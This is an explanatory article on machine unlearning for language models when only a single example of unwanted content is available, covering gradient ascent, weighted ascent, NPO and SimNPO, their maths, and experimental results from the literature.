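# Machine unlearning when only one example of the unwanted content is available

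## What it means to unlearn from one example

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that develops methods for changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it, or so that it no longer produces chosen content. Privacy law first motivated the field. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right, with exceptions, to make companies erase their personal data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that machine-learning researchers often extend this right to models trained on the data, though lawyers still dispute this. Removing a person's data from a neural network is harder than deleting a row from a database, because each piece of training data slightly affects millions or billions of numerical parameters. The only straightforward way to remove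 the data is to train a new model without them. This is usually too expensive for a large language model, so unlearning methods alter the existing model instead.

Requests tend to arrive one at a time. A person who invokes Article 17 is one of the thousands or millions whose data went into the model. A company could retrain once for a batch of requests, but Bogen and colleagues expect that it might still have to retrain many times. Other requests start when a user notices one bad answer. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites the chatbot Iruda, which drew a lawsuit in 2021 after it gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Someone who finds her address in a chatbot's reply can report that reply, but she can't list the training documents behind it, and the company may not have such a list either.

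Most research has studied larger requests. A common benchmark, *TOFU* (2024), consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Its standard tasks, as described in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), are to forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors, or 40, 200 or 400 questions. In *RePAIR*, Rachapudi, Singh and colleagues (2026) cut the forget data to one example, and all six standard methods they tried failed, leaving the model's accuracy on the unwanted content at 100 percent.

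### Probability, loss and the training step

Rachapudi and colleagues illustrate their system with an invented private person, Maya Taylor, a 32-year-old lawyer based in Dubai. Suppose a model's training data include the question "What does Maya Taylor do?" and the answer "She is a lawyer in Dubai", and she wants the model to stop giving that answer.

A language model does not hold the answer as a sentence. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens before it:

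p(answer | question) = p(y₁ | question) × p(y₂ | question, y₁) × … × p(y_T | question, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If the model gives the six words of the answer the probabilities 0.9, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.39. The loss on this example is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.95, which equals the sum of the negative logarithms for the separate tokens. An answer with probability 1 has a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The sum weights all tokens equally. If the probability of "Dubai" alone falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the loss rises to about 5.4, but the model is still likely to write that she is a lawyer. The loss would also rise if "She" or "is" became improbable, but that would not protect her privacy and would somewhat harm the model's English.

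The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. An ordinary training step moves every parameter a little way against its gradient:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step (Jang and colleagues used 0.00005). Training repeats this step over batches of examples, averaging the gradients in each batch, which makes the training text more probable.

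### The forget set, the retain set and the ideal result

The forget set contains the examples given to the unlearning algorithm as content to remove. In Maya Taylor's case, it holds one question and one answer. The retain set contains examples that the algorithm uses to preserve the model's other knowledge and skills. Formally, it is all the remaining training data, but in practice it is often a modest sample of that data.

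Most definitions of success refer to a model that nobody has built, the one that would result from training again without the forget set. This is the retraining standard. Two training runs on identical data end with somewhat different parameters, because the starting values and the order of the batches are random, so the formal version compares probabilities. For any set R of possible models, it requires

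P(unlearned model in R) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in R) + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are close to zero, nobody who inspects the parameters can tell with any confidence whether the model came from unlearning or from honest retraining. For large language models the retrained model is usually out of reach. Benchmarks such as *TOFU* get round this by teaching the invented authors to a model through fine-tuning, a short further round of training, and then fine-tuning a second copy on the retain set only.

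Most practical methods aim at the standard indirectly, by minimizing a sum of two losses. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual form:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ; forget set) + λ L_retain(θ; retain set)

The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss. The weight λ sets the trade-off between forgetting and damage elsewhere. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent (GA) reverses the sign of the ordinary loss, so each step makes the forget answer less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget answer as a rejected response, and its gradient shrinks as that answer becomes less likely. An epoch is one pass through the training examples, so with a single forget example it may contain only one forget step.

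Neither part of this sum measures distance from the retrained model. A low value shows that the answer has become improbable while the retain examples have not, but the answer might well still be probable under a retrained model.

### Removing a record and removing content

Suppose the training data also includes a law firm's staff page, a conference program and a local news story that mention Maya Taylor's job. A model retrained without the one question and answer would still learn from these sources that she is a lawyer in Dubai, and would very likely keep giving that answer. This result would be a perfect success under the retraining standard, but she would consider it a failure.

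Record removal means undoing the influence of one particular training example. Content removal means stopping the model from giving a fact, a text or a behavior in any form, where the example is only one instance. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call record removal "untraining" and keep the word "unlearning" for content removal. By their definitions, record removal should produce a model that matches one trained on everything except the forget set, while content removal should produce a model that matches one trained on everything except the examples that carry the content. The forget set may be a small part of those examples, and the two goals coincide only if it contains all of them.

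How much record removal and content removal differ in a given case depends on memorization. The usual memorization score for a record is the probability that a model trained with it gives the right answer, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. If three other pages state Maya Taylor's profession, her record may score near zero. Removing the content then requires a substantial change to the model, even though removing the record requires none. Triantafillou and colleagues make the same point about differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence any single record can have. A model trained this way needs no further change to remove one record.

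Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured the gap by retraining. They trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and collected 50-token passages whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the passages word for word. Much of that figure comes from counting only exact copies as the record, which left near-duplicates and shorter fragments in the data. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced the figure to about 1 percent. Some of the remaining passages were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them in training. The stricter filter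 would help little in Maya Taylor's case, however, because it matches strings of tokens, and a fact about a person can survive in a sentence that shares hardly any string with the original.

*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "real" forget set, the statements that occur in the training data, from an "ideal" one that adds every paraphrase and logical consequence of those statements, even those nobody ever wrote down. Measured against the ideal set, a method can under-forget or over-forget. It under-forgets if the content still comes out when someone rewords the question or asks it indirectly. For example, the model might decline to say what Maya Taylor does but name her when asked for lawyers in Dubai. A method over-forgets if it damages knowledge outside the request, for example if the model can no longer say what a lawyer is.

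Triantafillou and colleagues class privacy requests as record removal. That suits a person who objects to a company having used her data, but it suits Maya Taylor less well because she objects to what strangers can learn by asking the model. An output filter that blocks her name might satisfy her sooner than either kind of removal. Bogen and colleagues, however, count such suppression as a separate goal, with different technical methods and possibly a different legal standing, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

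### Why one record is usually easy and one instance is hard

For record removal, a small forget set is an advantage. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* for linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of their inputs. They call a removal certified if it meets the probability requirement above for any record someone asks to delete. Their training loss is the sum of the losses on n records plus a penalty on large weights, with strength ρ per record. The loss must be smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point).

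At that lowest point the gradients of all the records and of the penalty cancel exactly. Take one record away, along with its share of the penalty, and a small imbalance remains. If no single record's gradient is longer than some constant C, the length of the imbalance is at most 2C. The remaining n − 1 records still form a bowl, and because of the penalty its curvature is at least ρ(n − 1) in every direction. An imbalance of a given size can shift the bottom of a steep bowl only a little, so the retrained weights lie no further from the old ones than

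2C / (ρ(n − 1))

With C = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.2 for a thousand records and about 0.002 for a hundred thousand. The change a deletion requires shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Guo and colleagues make the correction with one Newton step, which divides the imbalance by the measured curvature and lands very near the new lowest point. The step alone is not enough for a certificate, because a tiny nonzero weight can still reveal that a record was used if the weight would have been exactly zero without it. They therefore also add a random term to the loss during the original training, large enough to mask the step's remaining error. On a task of telling handwritten 3s from 8s, a removal took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for training.

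The result has limits that matter for language models. The Newton step uses curvature computed from all the remaining data, and impossibility results exist for deletion algorithms that receive only the forget set. The size of the step also varies considerably between records. Oddly shaped digits needed the largest corrections, while typical 3s and 8s needed very little. If only one document in the training data mentions Maya Taylor, that document is similarly unusual, and the model is more likely to have memorized it. The proof also does not cover losses with many local minima, which neural networks have. For a large language model, the 1/n argument is a reason to expect that one ordinary record out of billions left little trace, but it does not guarantee this.

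None of this helps remove content when only one instance is available. The target there is a model trained without any of the documents that carry the content, and in Guo and colleagues' analysis the imbalance can grow in proportion to the number of records removed. The algorithm could handle a larger step if it had a list of the documents to count, but one question and answer does not identify them. "She is a lawyer in Dubai" could be an example of Maya Taylor's job, everything about Maya Taylor, biographical facts about private people, or sentences about Dubai. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a partial forget set does not uniquely specify the behavior to remove, and they list how large it must be as an open question. They also cite experiments by Goel and colleagues (2024) on corrupted training data, in which methods built for record removal failed catastrophically when given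 only part of the corrupted examples. The person making the request may not have even a partial list. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, observe that a request to a language model need not identify any training records, since the fact may come from sources that nobody has traced.

### What "one-shot" counts

Claims about "one-shot" or "single" unlearning are easy to misread because they can mean one forget example, one weight update or one gradient computation. An algorithm that takes fifty gradient ascent steps on Maya Taylor's answer uses one example and fifty updates. By contrast, the "one-shot" method in *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) computes a single change to each weight matrix it edits, but uses hundreds of forget questions to do so in its *TOFU* tests.

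*Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2024) presents SLUG, a method that changes only one layer of a model. One task is to make CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, unable to recognize a chosen celebrity. SLUG computes the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss once each, at the original weights. It then looks for a layer where the forget gradient is large relative to the weights and points in a direction unrelated to the retain gradient, so that changing the layer should affect the celebrity and little else. SLUG moves that layer's weights in a straight line along the forget gradient and chooses the distance with a ten-step search, testing the altered model on a small validation set.

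In these tests, SLUG reduced recognition of the chosen celebrity from 73 percent to zero. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, fell from 60.1 to 60.0 percent, and accuracy on a set of celebrity faces fell from 61.4 to 58.3 percent. Gradient ascent with a well-chosen learning rate also reduced recognition to zero and kept ImageNet accuracy at 60.0 percent, but its accuracy on celebrity faces fell to 53.9 percent, so SLUG was more accurate mainly on content similar to what was removed.

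The forget set for each celebrity held between 1,000 and 6,000 captioned images. A gradient averaged over that many images mostly reflects what they have in common, which is the person. A gradient from one photograph would mix the face with that photograph's lighting, clothes and background, and there would be no other photographs of the person for tuning the step size.

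## Gradient ascent on a single example

Gradient ascent is the simplest way to use Maya Taylor's one question and answer for unlearning. It needs no retain set, second model or replacement answer. Whether it works on a single example depends largely on how firmly the model has memorized the answer and on when the process stops, as the arithmetic for one token shows.

### The update for one token

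A language model first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

If y is the token to forget, the loss is −log p_y. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where e_y is a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 for the target token and a 0 for every other token. An ascent step of size η therefore changes the logits like this:

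z ← z − η(e_y − p)

The target's logit falls by η(1 − p_y), and each other token's logit rises by η times its own probability. In a full network, the step changes the logits indirectly, by changing the parameters. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives the rule exactly for a model in which only the last layer learns. There, η is the learning rate times the squared length of that layer's input vector.

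Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, the first token is the target, and η is 1. The logits change by −0.1, +0.09 and +0.01, and the new probabilities are about 0.882, 0.107 and 0.011. The target's probability falls by 0.018, and almost all of that goes to the second token.

The factor 1 − p_y makes the method slow to start. A memorized token with a probability of 0.999 gets a push of only 0.001, a hundredth of the push in the example. If the token has a single competitor and η stays at 1, ascent needs about 500 steps to lower its probability from 0.999 to 0.5, but only six steps from 0.9. Another five steps take it from 0.5 to below 0.001. *CE-U* (2025) treats this pattern as a design flaw and reverses it. Its loss trains the model toward the model's own predictions with the unwanted token left out. This makes the push on that token proportional to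 p_y, so it is large at first and small once the token is unlikely.

Under plain ascent, the push approaches η as p_y approaches zero, so the updates don't stop on their own. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) notes that the objective has no lower bound and no stationary point. In its runs, the loss on retain data exploded within tens of steps, and the model's utility score ended at zero. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that both weights and gradients can diverge under ascent. Later methods limit the push. NPO weakens it gradually, while the forget loss in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) has a gradient of exactly zero once the target's lead over a group of competing tokens drops below a set threshold.

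The step counts above assume plain gradient steps, but most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. On the first step, this division almost completely cancels the gradient's size, so a gradient a thousand times smaller produces a step of nearly the same length. The probability of a firmly memorized answer can therefore start to fall much sooner than the factor 1 − p_y suggests.

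However, Adam does not even out the pushes on different tokens within an answer, because their gradients are added together before Adam rescales the sum. In "She is a lawyer in Dubai", "in" had a probability of 0.7 and gets the largest push, 0.3, while "Dubai" gets 0.1. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on the token with the lowest probability, and here that token has no bearing on her privacy.

### Where the lost probability goes

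Probabilities must sum to one, so whatever the target loses, other tokens gain. The rule for how they share it is short. If Δz_i is the change in a token's logit, then

new p_i / old p_i = e^(Δz_i) / Σ_j p_j e^(Δz_j)

The denominator is an average over all tokens, weighted by their old probabilities. The target is the only token whose logit falls, so it is below the average and always loses probability. The most probable alternative has the largest logit rise, so it always gains probability. Any other token gains probability only if its rise is above the average.

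In the first example all the alternatives gained, because the target's heavy weight pulled the average down. Now suppose ascent has nearly finished, and the probabilities are 0.01 for the target, 0.9 for the new favorite and 0.09 for a third token. One more step with η = 1 gives about 0.002, 0.956 and 0.043. The third token is unrelated to the request, but it loses more than half of its probability to the favorite. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It gets stronger as the target becomes less likely and the distribution more peaked. For a memorized answer, the first steps are therefore fairly harmless, and the damage comes from continuing once the answer is already unlikely.

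Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train a model to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. They used models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked many kinds of response to 500 prompts. Over eight epochs, almost all the responses became less probable, eventually including the preferred ones. But the text made of the model's top choice at each position became more probable, with its average log-probability rising from −113 to −63. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why DPO-trained models fall into repeating phrases. The experiment is only indirect evidence about unlearning, because DPO also trains the model toward preferred answers and its rejected answers are often unlikely from the start. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a later treatment of the same theory,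 does list machine unlearning among the settings where negative gradients occur.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*. They applied ascent to the 400-question *TOFU* task with a one-billion-parameter model. When asked about the professions of an invented author's parents, the model repeated the word "always". All three standard metrics gave this reply a perfect forgetting score. With NPO, the output stayed fluent but the content survived. The model had originally answered that another author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience", and afterward it answered "She mainly writes in English." Li and colleagues attribute this to squeezing as well, arguing that the most likely alternatives to a memorized answer are often paraphrases of it.

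That view is plausible for whole answers, though less so for single tokens. The runner-up to "lawyer" might be "solicitor", which would leave Maya Taylor no better off, or "doctor", which would protect her by making the model state a falsehood. The loss does not distinguish between the two. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) makes the more general point that softmax can only move probability elsewhere, and that some of it will go to text with the same meaning. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that ascent can even succeed by raising the logits of other tokens while leaving the target's logit unchanged.

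### How one step reaches other prompts

The forget set contains one wording of one question, but a step changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt. For a small step, calculus gives the effect on any other example:

change in loss(other) ≈ η ∇L(other) · ∇L(forget)

The dot product is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions, and zero when they are perpendicular. Suppose that a paraphrase of Maya Taylor's question has a gradient as long as the original's, and that the cosine of the angle between them stays at 0.2. When the loss on the original has risen by 5, the loss on the paraphrase has risen by about 1. The probability of the original answer has then fallen by a factor of about 150, and that of the paraphrased answer by a factor of less than three. The loss on a sentence about another lawyer would rise by the same amount as the loss on the paraphrase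 if its gradient had the same length and cosine. The dot product therefore accounts for both under-forgetting, which happens when the gradients of related prompts are too dissimilar, and over-forgetting, which happens when those of unrelated prompts are too similar.

Ren and Sutherland split the product into three factors. For an ascent step on question x and answer y, the change in the log-probabilities at another question x′ is

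Δ log p(· | x′) ≈ η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

G is the push from the previous pages, p − e_y. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is a matrix of dot products between the gradients of the logits at the two questions. It measures how similarly the model treats the two questions. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities at x′.

K need not match a human sense of similarity. It did in a network trained on handwritten digits, where learning a 4 also raised the probability of 4 for images of 9s. The match was less clear in language models. Ren and Sutherland had ChatGPT rewrite training answers, either keeping the meaning and changing the words or keeping the format and changing the meaning. During ordinary fine-tuning, the same-format versions usually ended up more probable than the same-meaning ones. Ren and Sutherland cautiously suggest that the model is affected more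 by a sentence's form than by its content.

If the same holds for ascent, a step on "She is a lawyer in Dubai" could lower the probability of "She is a baker in Lisbon" more than that of "Ms. Taylor practices law in the Emirates". A larger forget set with varied wording could offset this.

The formula is hard to use in practice. For a language model, K involves matrices with a row for every vocabulary token and a column for every parameter, so Ren and Sutherland estimated a lower bound from observed changes instead of computing it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests, but only for the first token of the reply. Adam also changes the direction of the step, so influence estimates such as those in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) use gradients that Adam has already rescaled. Over many steps, the prediction also depends on the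 similarities staying roughly stable. Ren and Sutherland found that they do late in training, but they may well not when ascent drives a model toward collapse.

### Early evidence on single sequences

Jang and colleagues tried plain ascent on language models in 2022, before any of this theory was available. They used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The forget examples were 200-token passages from its training data, chosen from a public collection of easily extracted text. Each run removed 1, 4, 8, 32 or 128 passages at once. The batch always held the whole forget set, so one epoch was one step.

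The stopping rule used two scores. Memorization accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true text up to that point. Extraction likelihood is the share of ten-token runs in the model's output that also occur in the true remainder of the passage, averaged over many starting points. A passage counted as forgotten once both scores were no higher than the model's averages on 10,000 passages it had never seen. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, these averages were 33.3 percent for memorization accuracy and 5.7 percent for extraction likelihood. The first is far above zero because much of any English text is predictable.

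By this standard, ascent on one passage worked in all 15 runs, five for each model, and took between 4 and 14 steps. The table gives mean accuracy on nine reasoning and language benchmarks, averaged over five runs.

| Model size | Before | 1 passage | 32 passages | 128 passages | Steps for 1 passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 43.4% | 43.2% | 39.9% | 35.9% | 5–14 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.8% | 49.4% | 49.7% | 44.1% | 4–10 |
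| 2.7 billion | 52.3% | 51.8% | 51.9% | 44.4% | 6–10 |

A single example can therefore be enough for gradient ascent to act on, so the failures that Rachapudi and colleagues reported for six standard methods must have another cause. The number of steps is an obvious candidate.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the smallest model scored 37.6 percent before unlearning. Removing one passage lowered its score to 24.9 percent, while removing a different passage in a separate run raised it to 44.9 percent. The effect also depended on the kind of text. In another test, with eight passages and ten epochs, removing emails lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 0.4 points, while removing patent descriptions lowered it by 4.5 points.

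Multiple-choice benchmarks may also miss damage to the model's writing. In Jang and colleagues' 32-passage runs, the smallest model's dialogue score fell from 9.4 to 2.6, even though its benchmark average fell by only 3.5 points. The largest model's dialogue score fell only from 11.5 to 11.1.

These runs seem to show the overshoot that the one-token derivation predicts. One single-passage run on the largest model ended with a memorization accuracy of 3 percent, far below the threshold of 34 percent, which means the model had become much worse at this passage than at text it had never seen.

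Both parts of the stopping rule test verbatim recall, since they prompt the model with the passage's own opening words. One example was a publisher's list of office addresses. Before unlearning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model completed the list perfectly. Afterward it reproduced about 3 percent of the remainder and produced phrases such as "Level two: Great. Level three: Awesome." This is good evidence that the model no longer reproduces the passage verbatim. It doesn't show whether the model would still give the London address to someone who asked for it in a plain question, which is the kind of question Maya Taylor worries about.

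Jang and colleagues also compared removing 128 passages at once with removing them in four groups of 32. Removing them in groups caused almost no loss of accuracy, the early groups stayed forgotten, and the later groups needed only one or two epochs. Jang and colleagues suspect that the passages resembled one another, so that removing some had partly removed the rest. With only four groups of 32 passages, the experiment gives limited support for handling requests one at a time, although it is sometimes cited for that purpose. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024), by contrast, finds that earlier methods degrade a model significantly over successive deletions.

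For the larger sets, Jang and colleagues stopped when the average scores passed the thresholds. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, repeated the procedure with 32 passages and checked each one individually. The average memorization accuracy was below 33 percent, as the rule required, but five passages were still above 60 percent and eight had fallen below 10 percent. They consider both groups a privacy risk because the first is still easy to extract, and accuracy on the second is so unnaturally low that it can reveal to someone with access to the model's weights that the text was once in the training data.

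Their remedy, selective gradient ascent, applies the ascent step only to passages above an upper limit and rechecks every passage after each epoch. Once no passage exceeds the limit, it continues with the most memorized ones until the average is low enough. With 16 passages and the 2.7-billion-parameter model, ordinary ascent left an average of 7.0 passages outside the range of 15 to 60 percent, while the selective version left 0.8. The two versions had almost the same dialogue scores. With the 125-million-parameter model, both versions lowered the dialogue score by about 80 percent.

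With a single forget example there is nothing to select, so Bărbulescu and Triantafillou's method reduces to the gradient ascent that Jang and colleagues used. The passage can still be judged by its own score, with both a lower and an upper limit. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou also warn against treating a large request as a series of single ones, because passages may share phrases and the result then depends on the order of removal.

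They raise a related problem with task arithmetic, a method that fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. If the model already knows the text well, they argue, fine-tuning hardly changes the weights, which leaves little to subtract. The cause is again the factor 1 − p_y, since ordinary training and ascent use the same gradient with opposite signs. They therefore run selective ascent for a few epochs to weaken the model's memorization of the text before applying task arithmetic.

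### Excessive unlearning and weighted ascent

Three years after the first experiments, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, measured step by step what ascent does to the rest of a model. Their tool, the G-effect, is the dot product from the formula for other prompts, with whole datasets in place of single examples:

G-effect = ∇R(D) · ∇L_u

Here L_u is the unlearning objective that the algorithm minimizes, and R is the ordinary loss on a dataset D. A negative G-effect means the next step will raise the loss on D. A good method has a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or more on everything else.

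They computed the G-effect for Llama-2-7B on the *TOFU* task with 200 forget questions, over about 60 steps. Under gradient ascent, the G-effect on the forget set began near zero and fell to about −350,000, with the worst values between steps 20 and 40. The G-effect on the retained data followed a similar curve at a similar scale. Most of the damage was in the layers nearest the input. Other objectives did far less harm, and even plain ascent could remove more than it damaged if its extent was well controlled. This fits Jang and colleagues' good results with a strict stopping rule. It also fits the remark in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) that ascent often works on small datasets over a few epochs but collapses when prolonged.

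Wang and colleagues trace the excess to a factor they call inverse confidence. The gradient of log p is (1/p)∇p, so the less likely a token has become, the more weight it receives. This is consistent with the logit derivation, where the push never exceeds η, because ∇p for the target's logit is p(1 − p), and multiplying by 1/p leaves 1 − p. At the level of the logits, the excess comes from a push that continues at full strength after the token has already become unlikely.

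Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) multiplies each token's term by its current probability raised to a power α. If the weight counts as a fixed number during each step, the push on the target's logit becomes

p^α (1 − p)

which vanishes as p approaches zero. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as a form of early stopping, applied to each token separately. They used α = 5 for their smaller tasks. For Maya Taylor's answer this gives pushes of about 0.05 on "in", 0.06 on "Dubai" and 0.07 on "lawyer", so the preposition no longer dominates. But a token with a probability of 0.999 still gets a push of only 0.001. The weighting cures the runaway at the end and leaves the slow start to the optimizer.

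In the smallest *TOFU* task, with 40 forget questions, Wang and colleagues scored how much of the original answers they could still extract from Llama-2-7B. Every method included a penalty for changing the model's outputs on retain data, and the optimizer was a variant of Adam with a cap on the length of the gradient. Ascent cut the score on the forget questions from 0.80 to 0.06, but it also cut the score on retained questions from 0.83 to 0.43. WGA reached 0.08 on the forget questions and kept 0.67 on the retained ones. With 200 forget questions, the two methods differed more on the retained questions. Ascent brought both scores to nearly zero, while WGA removed almost all of the forget answers and kept a score of 0.47 on the retained questions.

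WGA's results are less clear by the retraining standard. *TOFU* includes a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's outputs with the retrained model's. WGA passed it comfortably in the 40-question task. In the 200-question task with Llama-2-7B, it did worse than both NPO and plain ascent, even though ascent had left that model useless. Wang and colleagues prefer their method because it preserves more of the model, but acknowledge that the disagreement between the measures needs further study. Even their smallest forget set had 40 questions about two authors, whereas Maya Taylor's request has only one example.

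## Preference-based unlearning on a single example

Weighted gradient ascent reduces its update on a token once that token has become unlikely. Negative preference optimization (NPO), an earlier method that many later papers use as a baseline, reduces its updates when the whole answer has become much less likely than it was in the original model. The reduction protects long runs from collapse, but the first NPO step on Maya Taylor's example is identical to a gradient ascent step.

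### Dropping the preferred answer

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which divides the current probability of each answer, preferred and rejected, by its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the original. If r_w is this ratio for the preferred answer and r the ratio for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

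L_DPO = −(1/β) log σ(β log r_w − β log r)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises from 0 to 1, and β is a positive constant. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's probability rises relative to its starting value.

An unlearning request contains a rejected answer but no preferred one. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed the r_w term and doubled what was left:

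L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

Unlike the ascent objective, this loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the ascent gradient multiplied by a weight W:

∇L_NPO = W ∇log p(answer | question), where W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Before the first step, the model and the reference model are the same, so r = 1 and W = 1 for every value of β. NPO therefore has no advantage over gradient ascent in a one-step run. Rachapudi and colleagues also remark that NPO is still based on gradient ascent, and both methods failed in their single-example comparison.

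The effects of ascent and NPO differ little at first and more as training continues. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that each full-strength step lowers the answer's log-probability by 1. After 10 steps, ascent has lowered it by 10 and NPO by about 8. The figures are 100 and 29 after 100 steps, and 1,000 and 53 after 1,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues prove this pattern more generally for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. They also show that NPO turns into ascent as β approaches zero.

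Adam does not undo this damping in a short run. Its running average of gradient sizes usually covers about the last thousand steps, so the large early gradients still dominate the average when W falls.

### Short answers and long passages

Many papers set β to 0.1, including *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026). With that value, W reaches 0.1 when log r is about −29.4. Because r compares whole answers, the corresponding change in each token's probability depends on the answer's length. The table shows how far the average token's probability has fallen, as a share of its original value, at two values of W.

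| Length of answer | W = 0.5 | W = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 16% | 0.7% |
| 20 tokens | 58% | 23% |
| 200 tokens | 95% | 86% |

W is still 0.67 when Maya Taylor's six-word answer has become a thousand times less likely. The damping therefore has little effect during the useful part of the run, and NPO behaves much like gradient ascent.

A long passage has the opposite problem. If the probabilities of all 200 tokens fall by the same factor, a token that began at 0.95 is still at about 0.82 when W reaches 0.1. It remains by far the most likely choice, so a model that always picks the most likely token would recite the whole passage. In practice the fall is uneven. Ten tokens that each drop to about 5 percent of their original probability would be enough to bring W to 0.1. This might interrupt the recitation at those points, but it would leave the other 190 tokens intact.

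Jang and colleagues counted a 200-token passage as forgotten once the model predicted it no better than unseen text. If unseen text has a loss of about 3 per token, the log-probability of a memorized passage must fall by nearly 600 to reach this threshold. With β = 0.1, the gradient weight W would then be about 10⁻²⁶, so NPO could reach the threshold only by overshooting in its first few steps. One long forget example therefore needs a smaller β than one short answer.

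*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) observed such a stall on the *TOFU* task with 200 forget questions. The average W fell to nearly zero soon after the first epoch, and the loss and the amount of extractable text changed little afterward. The paper calls this incomplete unlearning. It tuned β over values from 1 to 100, and a larger β makes the stall come earlier, so the timing may be different at β = 0.1.

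As *CALIBURN* (2026) points out, NPO also applies the same W to every token in the answer. The token "in" therefore still gets a larger push than "Dubai". Token-wise NPO, a variant from Wang and colleagues, computes the ratio separately for each token, so the length of the answer no longer affects the damping, but β has to be larger. With β = 4, for example, the weight on a token drops to 0.1 when its probability has fallen to 48 percent of the original.

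### SimNPO and the reference model

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that the reference model is the wrong baseline. An answer whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.45 gets the same W as one that falls from 0.01 to 0.005, although the second was already hard to extract. NPO can therefore focus on weakly memorized answers at the expense of strongly memorized ones. They also found that W stayed close to 1 for most answers during the first epoch, when much of the damage to the model occurred.

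Their method, SimNPO, removes the reference model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length, |y|. In its default form, the loss is

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y|) log p(answer | question))

If q is the average probability per token (the geometric mean), the weight on the ascent gradient becomes

W′ = (1/|y|) × 2q^β / (1 + q^β)

In SimNPO, the second factor no longer depends on length. With β = 2.5, for example, it starts at 0.81 for Maya Taylor's answer, where q is 0.85, and falls to 0.1 when q reaches 0.31. For a 200-token passage, it would also fall to 0.1 at q = 0.31, so SimNPO avoids the early stall on one long example.

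The factor 1/|y| matters less with only one forget example. It is meant to balance examples of different lengths, because a long answer otherwise adds up gradients from more tokens. In the 200-question *TOFU* task, NPO came closer to the retrained model on the longer half of the answers than on the shorter half. With one example, 1/|y| is a constant, and Adam cancels it if the forget loss is used alone. If there is also a retain loss, the factor only shifts the balance between the two losses, which λ already controls.

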